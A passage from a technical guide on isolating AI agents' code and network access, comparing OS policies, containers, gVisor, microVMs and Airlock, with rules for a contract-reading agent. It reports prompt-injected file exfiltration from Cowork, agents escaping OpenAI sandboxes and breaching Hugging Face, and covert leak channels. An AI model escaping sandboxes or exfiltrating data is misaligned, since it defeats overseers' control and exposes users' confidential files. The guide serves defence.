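3. The new process sets the "no new privileges" flag.
4. It checks which version of Landlock the machine has. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process permanently give up access to files.
5. It installs the file rules. The command may read and run programs in a fixed set of system folders, and may also create, change and delete files in one working folder.
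6. It moves to the working folder and runs the command.
7. A watchdog outside the sandbox collects the output. If time runs out, it kills the whole session, including anything still running in the background.

The order is important because the process restricts itself before any of the agent's code runs. Let *P* be the command and all its descendants, *W* the working folder, *R* the readable system folders and *T* the time limit. Su and Wen state four guarantees:

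- writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*: the command writes only in the working folder.
- reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*: it reads only there and in the system folders.
- net(*P*) = ∅: it has no network.
- wall(*P*) ≤ *T*: it finishes or dies within the time limit, which was 10 seconds in their experiments.

For the contract agent, *W* would be the output folder, and the company would add the mounted contracts to *R*. A script could then read every contract and write the table of renewal clauses, but it could not alter a contract or open the payroll records.

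The guarantees don't cover memory, disk space or the number of processes. The filter in step 1 recognises some self-copying programs, but it has the same weakness as any list of forbidden text, so a company using this design should add cgroups and a disk quota. Su and Wen rely on Landlock for file isolation, and use the filter for commands that could do damage even inside the working folder. The design also depends on the host's kernel, which both enforces the rules and handles the command's system calls.

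### Operating-system policies

Su and Wen's sandbox is the lightest kind, in which the host's own kernel checks what each process does. On macOS, the mechanism is Seatbelt, which takes a profile of permitted operations. Linux has several such mechanisms, which developers often combine. Landlock restricts files and some network access. Seccomp filters system calls, so a script can't use parts of the kernel it doesn't need. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of something the machine normally shares, such as its network or its set of mounted folders.

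OpenAI's Codex uses Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and access tokens from restricted accounts on Windows. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the Linux version makes the whole file system read-only and then makes the workspace writable. It keeps Git's folder read-only even there, which stops the agent from planting the hidden hooks described in the previous section. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar design for all three systems. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap, and Anthropic chose this approach partly so that users wouldn't have to manage a container.

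These policies start quickly. *Sandlock*, which combines Landlock and seccomp, adds about 5 milliseconds to a command. The Redis database ran at the same speed with and without it, apart from normal variation.

The code still shares the host's kernel, and a policy can easily leave something out. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can enclose the whole agent instead of just its shell commands, protects files such as Git hooks from changes. On Linux, it identifies the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't include those in a new project that the agent creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review anything the session created.

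Building such a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and several large agents don't have one. Pi's developers argue that a partial sandbox inside their small coding agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning is fair, but Pi's users still have to find a complete sandbox themselves.

### Containers and gVisor

A container combines namespaces and cgroups with an image, a prepared set of files that includes the programs the script needs. The script runs as if it were on a separate machine, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel.

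Containers vary a lot in strength, and Anthropic rates their isolation as "setup dependent". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a stricter setup than the usual defaults. The code runs under an ordinary account with all special privileges removed. The system files are read-only, the image is fixed to an exact version, and resource use is limited. The container also holds no token for the system that manages it, so a script cannot use one to start more containers.

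Starting a container takes longer than applying a policy. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured about 65 milliseconds for runc, the component that creates the container. Docker does more than create the container, and in Sandlock's test it took roughly a quarter of a second to run a trivial command, 44 times as long as Sandlock. Redis ran at about 76 per cent of its normal speed in Docker. Claude Code's example development container uses this type of isolation, with a firewall that blocks all destinations except those on its list.

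gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that answers the script's system calls itself and makes a much smaller range of requests to the host. The host kernel is still underneath, but hostile code has fewer ways to reach it. Programs that make many system calls slow down, and some don't work because gVisor's kernel doesn't behave exactly like Linux.

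Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in gVisor. The service has to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another, and Anthropic trusts gVisor more than newer software because skilled attackers have tested it for years. However, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies these devices. Like any virtual machine, a microVM has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host's virtualisation software or the hardware to reach the host.

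Amazon's Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, runs the company's Lambda service. Prasakis lists E2B, Vercel Sandbox and Docker's local agent sandboxes among the agent products that use microVMs. Anthropic's local Cowork sessions similarly run in a full virtual machine.

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ by a factor of about eight. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives a boot time of 125 milliseconds. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a new operating system for short cloud tasks, measured a median of 1,055 milliseconds. The longer figure covers the time from sending a request to receiving a small web server's reply, so it includes setting up the network and starting the server.

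Cloud providers can shorten that wait by restoring a snapshot of a machine that has already booted, which reduced Firecracker's time in the *Nanvix* test to 69 milliseconds. They can also keep machines ready. If customers request 100 machines a second and each takes 0.125 seconds to boot, the provider needs 100 × 0.125 = 12.5 machines in preparation at any moment, so it should keep at least 13 ready.

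*The Computer System Trail* puts Firecracker's memory overhead at 3 megabytes per machine, but that figure covers only the monitor. As *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) points out, the inner kernel and its services also need memory. This extra memory hardly matters for one contract agent, but it would add up for a provider with thousands of idle agents.

Strong isolation can also hide an agent from the people who should be watching it. Companies that considered Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

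### WebAssembly

WebAssembly instead puts the boundary in a language runtime. Developers compile a program into a simple, portable set of instructions. The runtime gives the program its own block of memory and access to only the outside functions that the developer has chosen. If the developer provides no function for opening files, the program can't open files.

The runtime is still an ordinary program on the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose whatever the runtime can reach. Capsule, an agent sandbox in Prasakis's list, uses this method. The method suits short calculations and small plug-ins. An agent that depends on a normal shell and existing packages would need versions of them compiled for WebAssembly, and the contract agent's PDF tools might not be available in that form. *Nanvix*'s comparison of start-up times doesn't include a WebAssembly runtime.

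### How much the start-up time matters

The table combines *Sandlock*'s approximate times for starting a command in each kind of sandbox with *Nanvix*'s measurements of the time to a web server's first reply.

| Mechanism | Starting a command | First reply from a small web server, median |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | 6 ms | Not measured |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | Not measured |
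| Docker, without administrator rights | 300 ms | Not measured |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 161 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 1,055 ms |
| Firecracker from a snapshot | Not listed | 69 ms |

Medians don't show occasional long delays. In the *Nanvix* test, the slowest 1 per cent of gVisor starts took about 1.2 seconds or more. The program may also take longer to start than the sandbox. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes earlier tests in which starting a program in Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime, took much longer than starting the sandbox around it.

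An agent also spends much of its time waiting for the model. Abdollahi and colleagues found that each step in ordinary tasks took about 8.5 seconds on average, most of it in model calls. Starting a new Docker container for every step would take a quarter of a second, adding about 3 per cent to the step time. Starting a new Firecracker machine would take 1.055 seconds, adding about 12 per cent. These are rough estimates because the timings come from different computers.

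A stateful agent can usually avoid even that delay by keeping one sandbox for the whole session. The contract agent would then wait one second on Monday morning and perhaps another on Wednesday. Start-up time matters much more for a harness that starts a new sandbox for each command, especially if it runs dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add about eight seconds of waiting to every minute of work.

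### What each side fears

*Sandlock* argues for light sandboxes with that second kind of harness in mind. A developer's agent runs many short commands, on a laptop where the developer may not have administrator rights. Containers and microVMs need images and configuration and add delays, which seem excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. The right policy can also change from one command to the next. For example, installing packages needs the network, but testing them usually doesn't.

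With a light sandbox, the harness can give each command its own rules and divide a task into stages. One stage might read the confidential contracts without network access and pass only its results to a later stage that can connect to a service. *Sandlock* warns that a compromised early stage could still put misleading text in those results.

Supporters of microVMs focus on the risk of a shared kernel. *Aquifer* (2026), a study of microVM snapshots, warns that one flaw in that kernel can compromise every customer on a server. Prasakis argues that a microVM keeps the agent from reaching the host's kernel directly. He leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a microVM, because that depends on the assumed attacker.

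Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what an attacker can do. *Sandlock* trusts the host's kernel, treats kernel flaws as out of scope, and recommends a microVM for hostile code from several customers. Prasakis assumes the agent is hostile and has full control inside its virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues assume the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs its virtual machines) may be hostile too.

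| | Process sandbox (Sandlock) | MicroVM (SideKernel) | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may be hostile | The code in the sandbox | Everything in the virtual machine, including its kernel | The agent's whole virtual machine and the host |
| What must hold | The host's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | The virtual machine monitor and the host | The processor, its firmware and a second virtual machine |
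| Main cost | About 5 ms per command | A slower start and more memory | Special hardware and slower data transfer |

Airlock, published in November 2026, responds to reports that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines, including several cases during training at OpenAI. It runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor hides from the host. The supervisor holds the real credentials, applies the rules for files and the network, and keeps the log.

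The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own, so it has to send every file request and connection to the supervisor's machine, which checks it first. These checks would still apply if the agent took control of its kernel. The host can delay the traffic between the two machines but cannot read or change it. Airlock also copies its log to an outside service that accepts only new entries, so an attacker who later took over the supervisor could not secretly rewrite the earlier record.

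Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock, 7 per cent longer than the 85.7 seconds it took without. Local work, such as commands and file access, took 33 per cent longer, but model calls made up most of the total time. Adding the outside log raised the average to 95 seconds, mainly because each new secure connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for its log entry. Large transfers between the two machines were 51 to 70 per cent slower than between two programs on one machine.

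These figures are estimates, because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features when the team built the system. The team used a small development board that imitates some of those features in software. The published tests measure speed and check that the system works, so they don't show how well it would contain a capable agent trying to escape. About 9,500 of the roughly 12,600 new lines of code are in the parts that must be trustworthy. The failure of Anthropic's custom proxy is a reason for caution about so much new code.

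Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of services the agent is allowed to contact, attempts to make the system unavailable, or any leaks through timing. If the contract agent had permission to send files to a supplier, Airlock would record the transfer and let it through.

Faster microVMs could weaken the speed argument for sharing a kernel. *Nanvix*'s own microVMs answered in 7 milliseconds when a supporting machine was already running, close to the 3 milliseconds of an ordinary process. The prototype can't yet replace a normal Linux machine, because it uses one processor core and runs only 32-bit programs compiled specially for it. But if later versions come close to that speed with ordinary software, convenience and flexible rules will be stronger reasons than speed for sharing a kernel.

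### Choosing the strength

How strong the isolation should be often depends on the number of tenants, meaning people or organisations whose data must stay separate. If several share a machine, each needs a separate kernel or at least gVisor, as on claude.ai. Tenants also need separate sandboxes when they use the machine at different times. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session.

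With a single tenant, the source of the code matters most. An agent that works only on its owner's files will mostly make honest mistakes, which an operating-system policy handles well. If outsiders wrote any of the code, packages or documents, the developer should assume somebody may deliberately attack the kernel. The same applies to a script the model wrote after reading outsiders' text, since prompt injection could have influenced the script.

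The developer should then consider what an attacker could reach after escaping the sandbox. If there is almost nothing to find, as on the empty rented machine described earlier, a well-configured container may be enough. A laptop with saved passwords justifies a sandbox with its own kernel. It is often easier to move valuable data off the machine than to strengthen the sandbox.

| Situation | Reasonable minimum |
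|---|---|
| One person's agent works on that person's own backed-up files | An operating-system policy with resource caps |
| The agent reads outsiders' material on a machine with other private data | A microVM |
| The agent reads outsiders' material on a machine that holds only this task | A hardened container |
| A service runs code for many customers | A microVM or gVisor sandbox for each customer |
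| A laboratory tests an agent's ability to break into computers | Separate machines, with controls and logs that the agent's machine cannot change |

Tests of hacking ability need more than a stronger sandbox. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) says ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but recommends a whole system of controls and monitoring for these tests.

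Developers can also combine mechanisms. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code's command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine. The outer boundary protects the host from a kernel attack, while the inner one applies narrower rules to each command. This suits the contract agent because its scripts process text from suppliers on a machine that also holds payroll records.

### Command requirements for the contract agent

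- The scripts run in a microVM that serves only this task. Other departments and clients get their own.
- If the company's server cannot run microVMs, the agent runs in a hardened container on a rented machine that holds nothing else.
- Inside the microVM, each command runs under an ordinary account that cannot gain privileges. An operating-system policy lets it read the contracts and write only to the output folder and a temporary folder.
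- Every program that a command starts inherits these limits.
- The technical staff cap time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. They could start with ten minutes, 4 gigabytes, 10 gigabytes and 100 processes, and adjust the figures after a trial run.
- When a script reaches a cap, the harness tells the agent which one and whether to retry.
- The microVM's image already contains the PDF tools and other packages, in fixed versions, so that routine work requires no installation.

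## Outbound network access

The contract agent's microVM helps protect the company's server, but a script with internet access could still send the contracts to a stranger.

### Why files and network need separate limits

Even if the company isolates its files perfectly, an open network lets a script send out anything it can read. Scripts can't open the payroll records or contracts from other tasks, but every contract mounted for this task is still exposed. A narrower mount exposes fewer contracts, but the agent always needs some to search.

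Suppose the company blocks the network but lets scripts use the host's files freely. A script can't send the payroll records anywhere, but it can delete them or copy salaries into the report. It can also change a program that later runs on the host with network access, so the network block is reliable only if the host's files are protected too.

In the phishing exercise described earlier, Claude sent secret keys from an employee's machine. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have prevented this, and names two: blocking the upload and keeping the folder of keys out of reach. Either would have been enough. The agent must be able to read the contracts, so blocking access can't protect them, and the egress limit matters more for them than for almost anything else on the machine.

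The company also has to enforce the limit somewhere that scripts can't change. Many programs can be configured to send their traffic through a proxy, but a script can ignore that setting. A firewall outside the microVM enforces the limit on every program by dropping all traffic except what goes to the proxy.

### Four settings, tested by installing a package

Package installation is a useful test of outbound network settings because it needs the network and often runs code written by strangers. Suppose the agent finds that some contracts are scans and needs a package that recognises text in images. The installer looks up the address of a registry, a public store of packages, and downloads the package and its dependencies.

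| Setting | Installing the package | Other work that breaks | How contract text could still leave over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails, unless a copy is already in the sandbox | Scripts can't look anything up or call a remote service | It can't, if the block is complete |
| Network during set-up only | Works before the task starts and fails afterwards | Any online work whose need appears halfway through | It can't, if the contracts arrive after the network closes |
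| Allowlist of domains | Works at any time, once the list has every domain the installer uses | Visits to sites that nobody expected | Through any function of a permitted domain that stores or forwards text |
| Rules on each request's method, path and account | Works for the packages that the rules cover | Programs that don't accept the proxy's certificate, and services that change their addresses | Inside a permitted request |

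An agent with no network access can still use the packages in the sandbox's image and install others from a read-only folder that the technical staff maintain. The network block must also cover DNS, which translates names such as "example.com" into network addresses, because a lookup is itself a message that can travel outside the company.

If the network is open only during set-up, the company should mount the contracts after the connection closes, because installation scripts are third-party code that could send the contracts elsewhere. After the agent's two-day wait, the workspace on Wednesday also contains a table of confidential renewal clauses, which the harness would expose if it repeated the set-up with the network on.

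An allowlist of domains is more flexible, but installers often download files from several domains, so installs may fail until someone adds the missing ones. Each addition is easy to approve because the problem it fixes is much more obvious than the risk it adds.

The most precise rules apply to individual requests. They can depend on the method (the type of request, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit it), the path (the part of the address after the domain), and the account whose credential the request carries. For a public registry, the company could permit only GET requests for approved packages and refuse any request with a credential, since public downloads rarely need one and uploads usually do. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy must decrypt it, as the credential proxies described earlier do.

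Even these rules let a little information out. If a script can request any of 1,000 approved packages, each request can convey about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Two requests are enough to encode a contract's renewal date within the next ten years. Someone would need to see the registry's logs to read the date, so this is a poor way to steal a whole folder of contracts. Installing packages from a local folder avoids the problem.

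### How data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

Cowork's allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without calling it. The same API accepts file uploads from all Anthropic customers. An outside party reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

The filter allowed the upload of the user's files because the destination domain was approved. It did not check whose account would receive them, so they went to a stranger even though the virtual machine had worked as intended.

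Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads requests to the company's API and passes only those carrying the session's own token, so a request with anyone else's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. The check therefore has to happen on the user's side, but code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a proxy there. A proxy on the host would be harder to attack, and it could probably make the same check if it knew which token belonged to which machine.

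Logs are of limited help in detecting this kind of leak. Anthropic points out that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised call that succeeded. The company would have to notice that an ordinary upload had gone to the wrong account.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork was allowed to reach Anthropic's API so that it could call the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

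The contract company could easily make the same mistake with its document store. If the store is in a public cloud, the provider may serve all its customers from one domain. An entry for that domain would let scripts fetch the company's contracts, but it could also let them write to another customer's storage. The company's own key would not prevent this, because a script could use the other customer's key.

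Before adding a domain, the company should therefore find out everything the service does. A code-hosting site offers downloads but may let anyone post comments or files. A search engine receives the text of each query. The most dangerous function is fetching a web address on request, as some translation and preview services do, because it can give the sandbox access to sites not on the allowlist.

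If a service has more functions than the task needs, the company can restrict the requests or use a small tool outside the sandbox to perform only the necessary action. A service is also easier to restrict if it gives each customer a separate domain.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, agents escaped OpenAI's research sandboxes through a package service that OpenAI let the sandboxes contact, then broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

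According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused all runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. Its new network controls are meant to stop a single compromised sandbox or supporting service from opening a route to the internet or to another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access that accounts hold all the time).

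OpenAI now requires stronger isolation both for code that a model writes and for software that the model's output could compromise. A package service needs this isolation because it receives requests from the agent's scripts, even though its code comes from an established supplier.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Better isolation would not have fixed the company's slow response. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

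Another failure followed on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS server. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

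In October, OpenAI announced a move to offline training in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) explains that the models now use a stored copy of the web. They can still practise searching and reading, but their requests no longer go to outside websites. However, stored pages can be out of date, and a model can't learn from them how a live service responds.

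OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, covers the policy that frontier training runs have no live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers that enforce this: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically and alerts the security team.

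OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the system that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and output also stops if the control system fails. But in 35 seconds, a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry about 44 megabytes, enough for the plain text of several hundred contracts. A company that wants to keep its contracts confidential has to block the connection beforehand.

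### How far offline training goes

OpenAI's policy covers training, so its customers' agents may still have internet access. Even inside OpenAI, employees can use a model for everyday work once it passes the necessary tests, and it may then have access to the internet, internal messages and source code. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from its customers', partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The contract company therefore has to choose its own network settings, whichever model it uses.

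Some people doubted that offline training was practical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting data centres from the internet would mean putting research teams inside them, and he wasn't sure the safety benefit justified that burden (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the*, 2026). OpenAI avoided much of the burden by removing the models' live internet access without disconnecting everything around them. Kitson reports that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, so complete isolation isn't feasible for now.

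Those remaining connections need protection. When OpenAI told its strongest models to break out of the new environment, some escaped their sandboxes through bugs in microVMs. OpenAI sent security fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor. These escapes give the contract company a good reason to block the network outside the microVM as well as inside it, so that an escaped script still can't send anything.

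### Permitted services are part of the boundary

The process sandbox by Su and Wen guarantees that a command has no network access. Once the company permits some services, the allowlist guarantees only that the command's direct connections go to those services. If a flaw or an overlooked function makes one of them pass on the command's requests, the command can also reach everything that service can reach. For a package service with open internet access, that is the whole internet.

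The sandbox's network limit therefore works only if every permitted service is secure, so the company has to maintain each service to the same standard as the sandbox. It has to install security updates promptly, limit the service's own connections and monitor its logs. Clients whose data must stay separate shouldn't share a service, because it can carry information between their sandboxes.

Each external service that a sandbox is permitted to reach adds risk. Suppose each service has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of developing a flaw that opens a way out of the sandbox. The yearly chance of at least one such flaw is 2 per cent with one service and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with ten. These figures are invented, but the increase in risk is a reason for a company to remove services it no longer needs from the allowlist.

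Avoiding the package service is better still. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's sandboxed agents did not need the caching proxy they could reach. OpenAI says it provided the package service to let them install certain software. Both can be right, because an agent can need a package without needing a live connection to the service that supplies it. Preparing packages in advance is harder for a laboratory with a huge variety of training tasks than for a company whose agent mostly reads PDFs.

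### Network requirements for the contract agent

- The microVM has no outbound network access, including DNS. A firewall outside it enforces the block, so the block remains if a script takes over the microVM.
- The program that connects to the document store runs outside the microVM, so the scripts don't need a connection to the store.
- If the agent needs another package, the technical staff download and check it on a separate machine, then add it to a read-only folder in the sandbox.
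- If a later task needs an online service, a proxy outside the sandbox limits the method, path and account of each request. The staff first list everything that the service can do.
- Each permitted service has a named person who installs its updates, checks its logs and removes it from the allowlist when the task ends.
- Any attempt to connect elsewhere pauses the agent and alerts the technical staff. The agent has no routine reason to go online, so there should be few false alarms.
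- The web preview uses an inbound connection, for which the company sets separate rules. Opening it doesn't give scripts permission to start outbound connections.

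## Exposing a service on a port

The contract agent's scripts can't connect to anything outside the sandbox, but the lawyer has to see the report. If the agent shows the report as a web page, her browser has to connect to a program inside the sandbox.

### From the agent's server to the lawyer's browser

In OpenAI's toolkit, the agent starts the service, the sandbox client exposes the port, and the developer's application shares the resulting preview URL. For the contract agent, the whole sequence would be:

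1. The technical staff declare a port by its number, here 8080, when they create the sandbox. When the toolkit runs on Daytona's sandboxes, a request for the URL of an undeclared port fails.
2. The agent starts a web server that listens on port 8080, so the sandbox's kernel passes it any connection that arrives there.
3. The sandbox provider creates a URL and forwards requests for it to that port.
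4. The harness gives the URL to the lawyer.
5. She opens it. Her browser's request goes to the provider's proxy, which passes it to the server, and the page comes back the same way.

A sandbox on the user's own computer needs a similar step. By default, a browser on the host can't reach a server inside one of Docker's local sandboxes. The user has to publish the server's port, which connects it to a port on the host.

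### Localhost and the network

A server that listens on 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network the machine is attached to. For a server in a sandbox, the "same machine" is the sandbox, so the provider usually can't reach a server on localhost. Cloudflare's *Preview URLs* and Runloop's *Open a Tunnel to a Service on a devbox* therefore tell developers to use 0.0.0.0. On a laptop with no sandbox or firewall, the same setting could let everyone on a café's wireless network connect to the server.

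Binding a service to localhost gives it only limited protection. Every program on the machine can still connect to it, and an outside web page may be able to make the user's browser send requests to a local port. Anthropic advises developers to treat local listeners with the same caution as inbound requests from the internet. The agent's choice of address isn't a reliable safeguard either, because any script can start a second server on 0.0.0.0.

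### Risks to the sandbox and to the visitor

The network limits in the previous section control the agent's outbound connections. An exposed port also lets outsiders connect to the agent's code, which the agent may have just written and nobody has reviewed. The examples in Cloudflare's *Ports*, Modal's *Networking and security* and Runloop's guide all start Python's built-in web server, which serves the files in the folder where it starts. If the agent started it one folder too high, a visitor could download every mounted contract.

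According to E2B's *Restrict public access*, the server for E2B's Code Interpreter listens on port 49999 and runs any code sent to it. If the sandbox is public, anyone with the URL for that port can run code there and read the files. Modal's technical chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer's unauthenticated endpoint let anyone run code in that customer's sandboxes, and that the agent in the July 2026 incident used it (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* recommends authentication, a list of permitted visitor addresses and limits on outbound traffic for anything open to the internet.

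The visitor is at risk too, because her browser runs whatever the agent put in the page. The page could show a fake login form. It could also leak contract text, since the lawyer's browser has the internet access that the sandbox lacks. Suppose the page includes an image from an outsider's server, with a renewal clause written into the image's URL. Her browser sends the clause to that server when it requests the image. The sandbox's firewall can't prevent this, because the request starts on her computer.

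The company can restrict such pages with a content security policy, a set of rules limiting what a page can run and load in the browser. Like the outbound limits, the policy has to come from a proxy outside the sandbox. Even a strict policy may not stop the lawyer from clicking a link that has contract text in its address. Daytona's *Preview* describes a warning page that appears when someone first opens a preview in a browser. The warning may make people more careful, but it doesn't limit what the previewed page can do, and developers can turn it off.

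### Authentication and expiry

Without authentication, anyone who obtains the URL can read the report. Cloudflare makes its URLs hard to guess by adding a random 16-character token. If each character is equally likely to be any of 36 letters and digits, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ possible tokens, so a stranger is much more likely to find the URL in a forwarded email or a shared chat than to guess it. Developers can instead choose their own token to keep the URL stable, but one like "api_v1", which appears in Cloudflare's examples, is easy to guess.

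For additional security, Cloudflare suggests having the application in the sandbox check for a password or similar secret. This suits an application that a developer wrote and controls. But the contract agent's scripts could read the secret or remove the check, so the company needs to check the lawyer's login outside the sandbox. On Cloudflare, requests to an exposed port first pass through the developer's program, which is a suitable place for this check.

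Login tokens can be awkward to use in a browser. Runloop's restricted mode requires a token in a request header, which a browser doesn't add when someone clicks a link, so a developer might make the preview public to avoid the problem. Daytona offers signed URLs, which contain the token and work with an ordinary click. Modal's tokens also work in a link, and the browser then keeps the token in a cookie. The developer can attach a user's identity to a Modal token, and the server in the sandbox then receives that identity in a header that visitors can't forge.

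An expiry time limits the harm from a leaked or forgotten link. Daytona's signed URLs last 60 seconds by default and 24 hours at most, so one URL can't cover the lawyer's two-day review. The harness could create a new one-hour link each time she logs in and asks for the report. If she does this three times, a working link will exist for at most three of the 48 hours.

### Restricting the port

A link to the report should open only the report's port. Other programs in the sandbox may be listening, such as a database or a notebook that runs any code typed into it. With Runloop, one URL can reach every port where a program listens on 0.0.0.0, because a visitor can change the port number in the address. If the agent had left a notebook listening this way, a visitor with the report's link could reach it too. Daytona's signed URLs and the URLs for Cloudflare's exposed ports each open only one port.

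### A separate web origin

The preview also needs its own web origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to keep sites apart. Suppose the lawyer approves reports in the harness's web application, and the preview has the same origin. A script in the report could then use her login to approve that report, and the harness would record the approval as valid although she never gave it.

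A subdomain such as "preview.company.com" has a different origin from "app.company.com", but the two can share cookies. If the login cookie covers all of "company.com", her browser will also send it to the preview. By default, Modal serves forwarded ports from its own domain. Cloudflare's exposed ports use subdomains of a domain the developer supplies, so the company should register a separate domain for previews.

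### No route to other systems

A visitor who takes over the agent's web server could try to use it to reach the harness or another client's sandbox. The microVM's outbound block should prevent this if it covers the company's internal network as well as the internet. E2B blocks connections from every sandbox to private network addresses and enforces the block outside the sandbox, where neither the agent nor the developer can turn it off. The harness can start every exchange itself, so it should also refuse connections from the sandbox.

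The forwarding system must not let visitors send their requests to another sandbox. Runloop lets a company's own proxy choose the destination with a header, but rejects the header unless the request carries a valid token for a restricted tunnel.

### When the sandbox resumes

A preview may become available again when the sandbox resumes, especially if a snapshot includes the running web server. By Wednesday, the workspace may contain the lawyer's confidential comments, and a link forwarded on Monday could expose them. The reviewer may also have moved to another case. The harness should therefore close the preview before the wait and check who is allowed to see it before reopening it.

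Providers don't necessarily do this automatically. Resumed E2B sandboxes keep the public or private setting they started with, and E2B's *Internet access* explains that developers can't change it on a running sandbox. Daytona's header token can't be revoked and still works after a pause, but stopping and restarting the sandbox replaces it. For a two-day wait, stopping the sandbox is therefore safer than pausing it. Signed URLs keep working after a restart until they expire or someone revokes them.

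Runloop has an optional setting that resumes a suspended sandbox whenever a web request arrives. This saves money because the sandbox runs only when someone needs it. But if the URL is public, anyone with the link can resume the sandbox, and so can an email scanner that checks links automatically.

### How the providers compare

The table covers the main ways to open a web service on five hosted platforms.

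| Provider | Default | Form of token | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, exposed port | Closed until the developer exposes the port, then public | Random or chosen text in the URL | Until the developer closes the port |
| Daytona | Private unless the developer marks the sandbox as public | A header token for the whole sandbox, or a signed URL for one port | Header token: until the sandbox stops. Signed URL: 60 seconds by default, 24 hours at most |
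| E2B | Private in projects created since 30 October 2026. Older projects stay public unless the owner has chosen otherwise | One traffic token per sandbox | No separate expiry listed |
| Modal | No inbound connections. Forwarded ports are public | A connect token in a header, link or cookie | No expiry listed |
| Runloop | Closed until the developer enables a tunnel, then public | A header token, in restricted mode only | Until the sandbox shuts down |

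"Public" here means that anyone with the URL can connect, so a random URL still gives some protection. Cloudflare warns developers that its preview URLs are public by default and that they should add authentication if they need it.

Runloop gives inconsistent advice about when to use a tunnel's public mode. Its *Tunnels v2* recommends the mode only for local development and testing, but Runloop's guide also suggests it for public demos and for sharing previews with collaborators. According to Runloop's developer reference, the public mode is the default, so a developer who enables a tunnel without choosing a mode gets the less secure one.

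Cloudflare also offers tunnels, which create a URL without using the exposed-port system. Cloudflare's *Tunnels* describes quick tunnels, whose random URLs change whenever the container restarts, and named tunnels, whose URLs stay the same. A stable URL is convenient for a long-running service, but an old link could work again after a restart, so a URL that changes is safer for the contract report.

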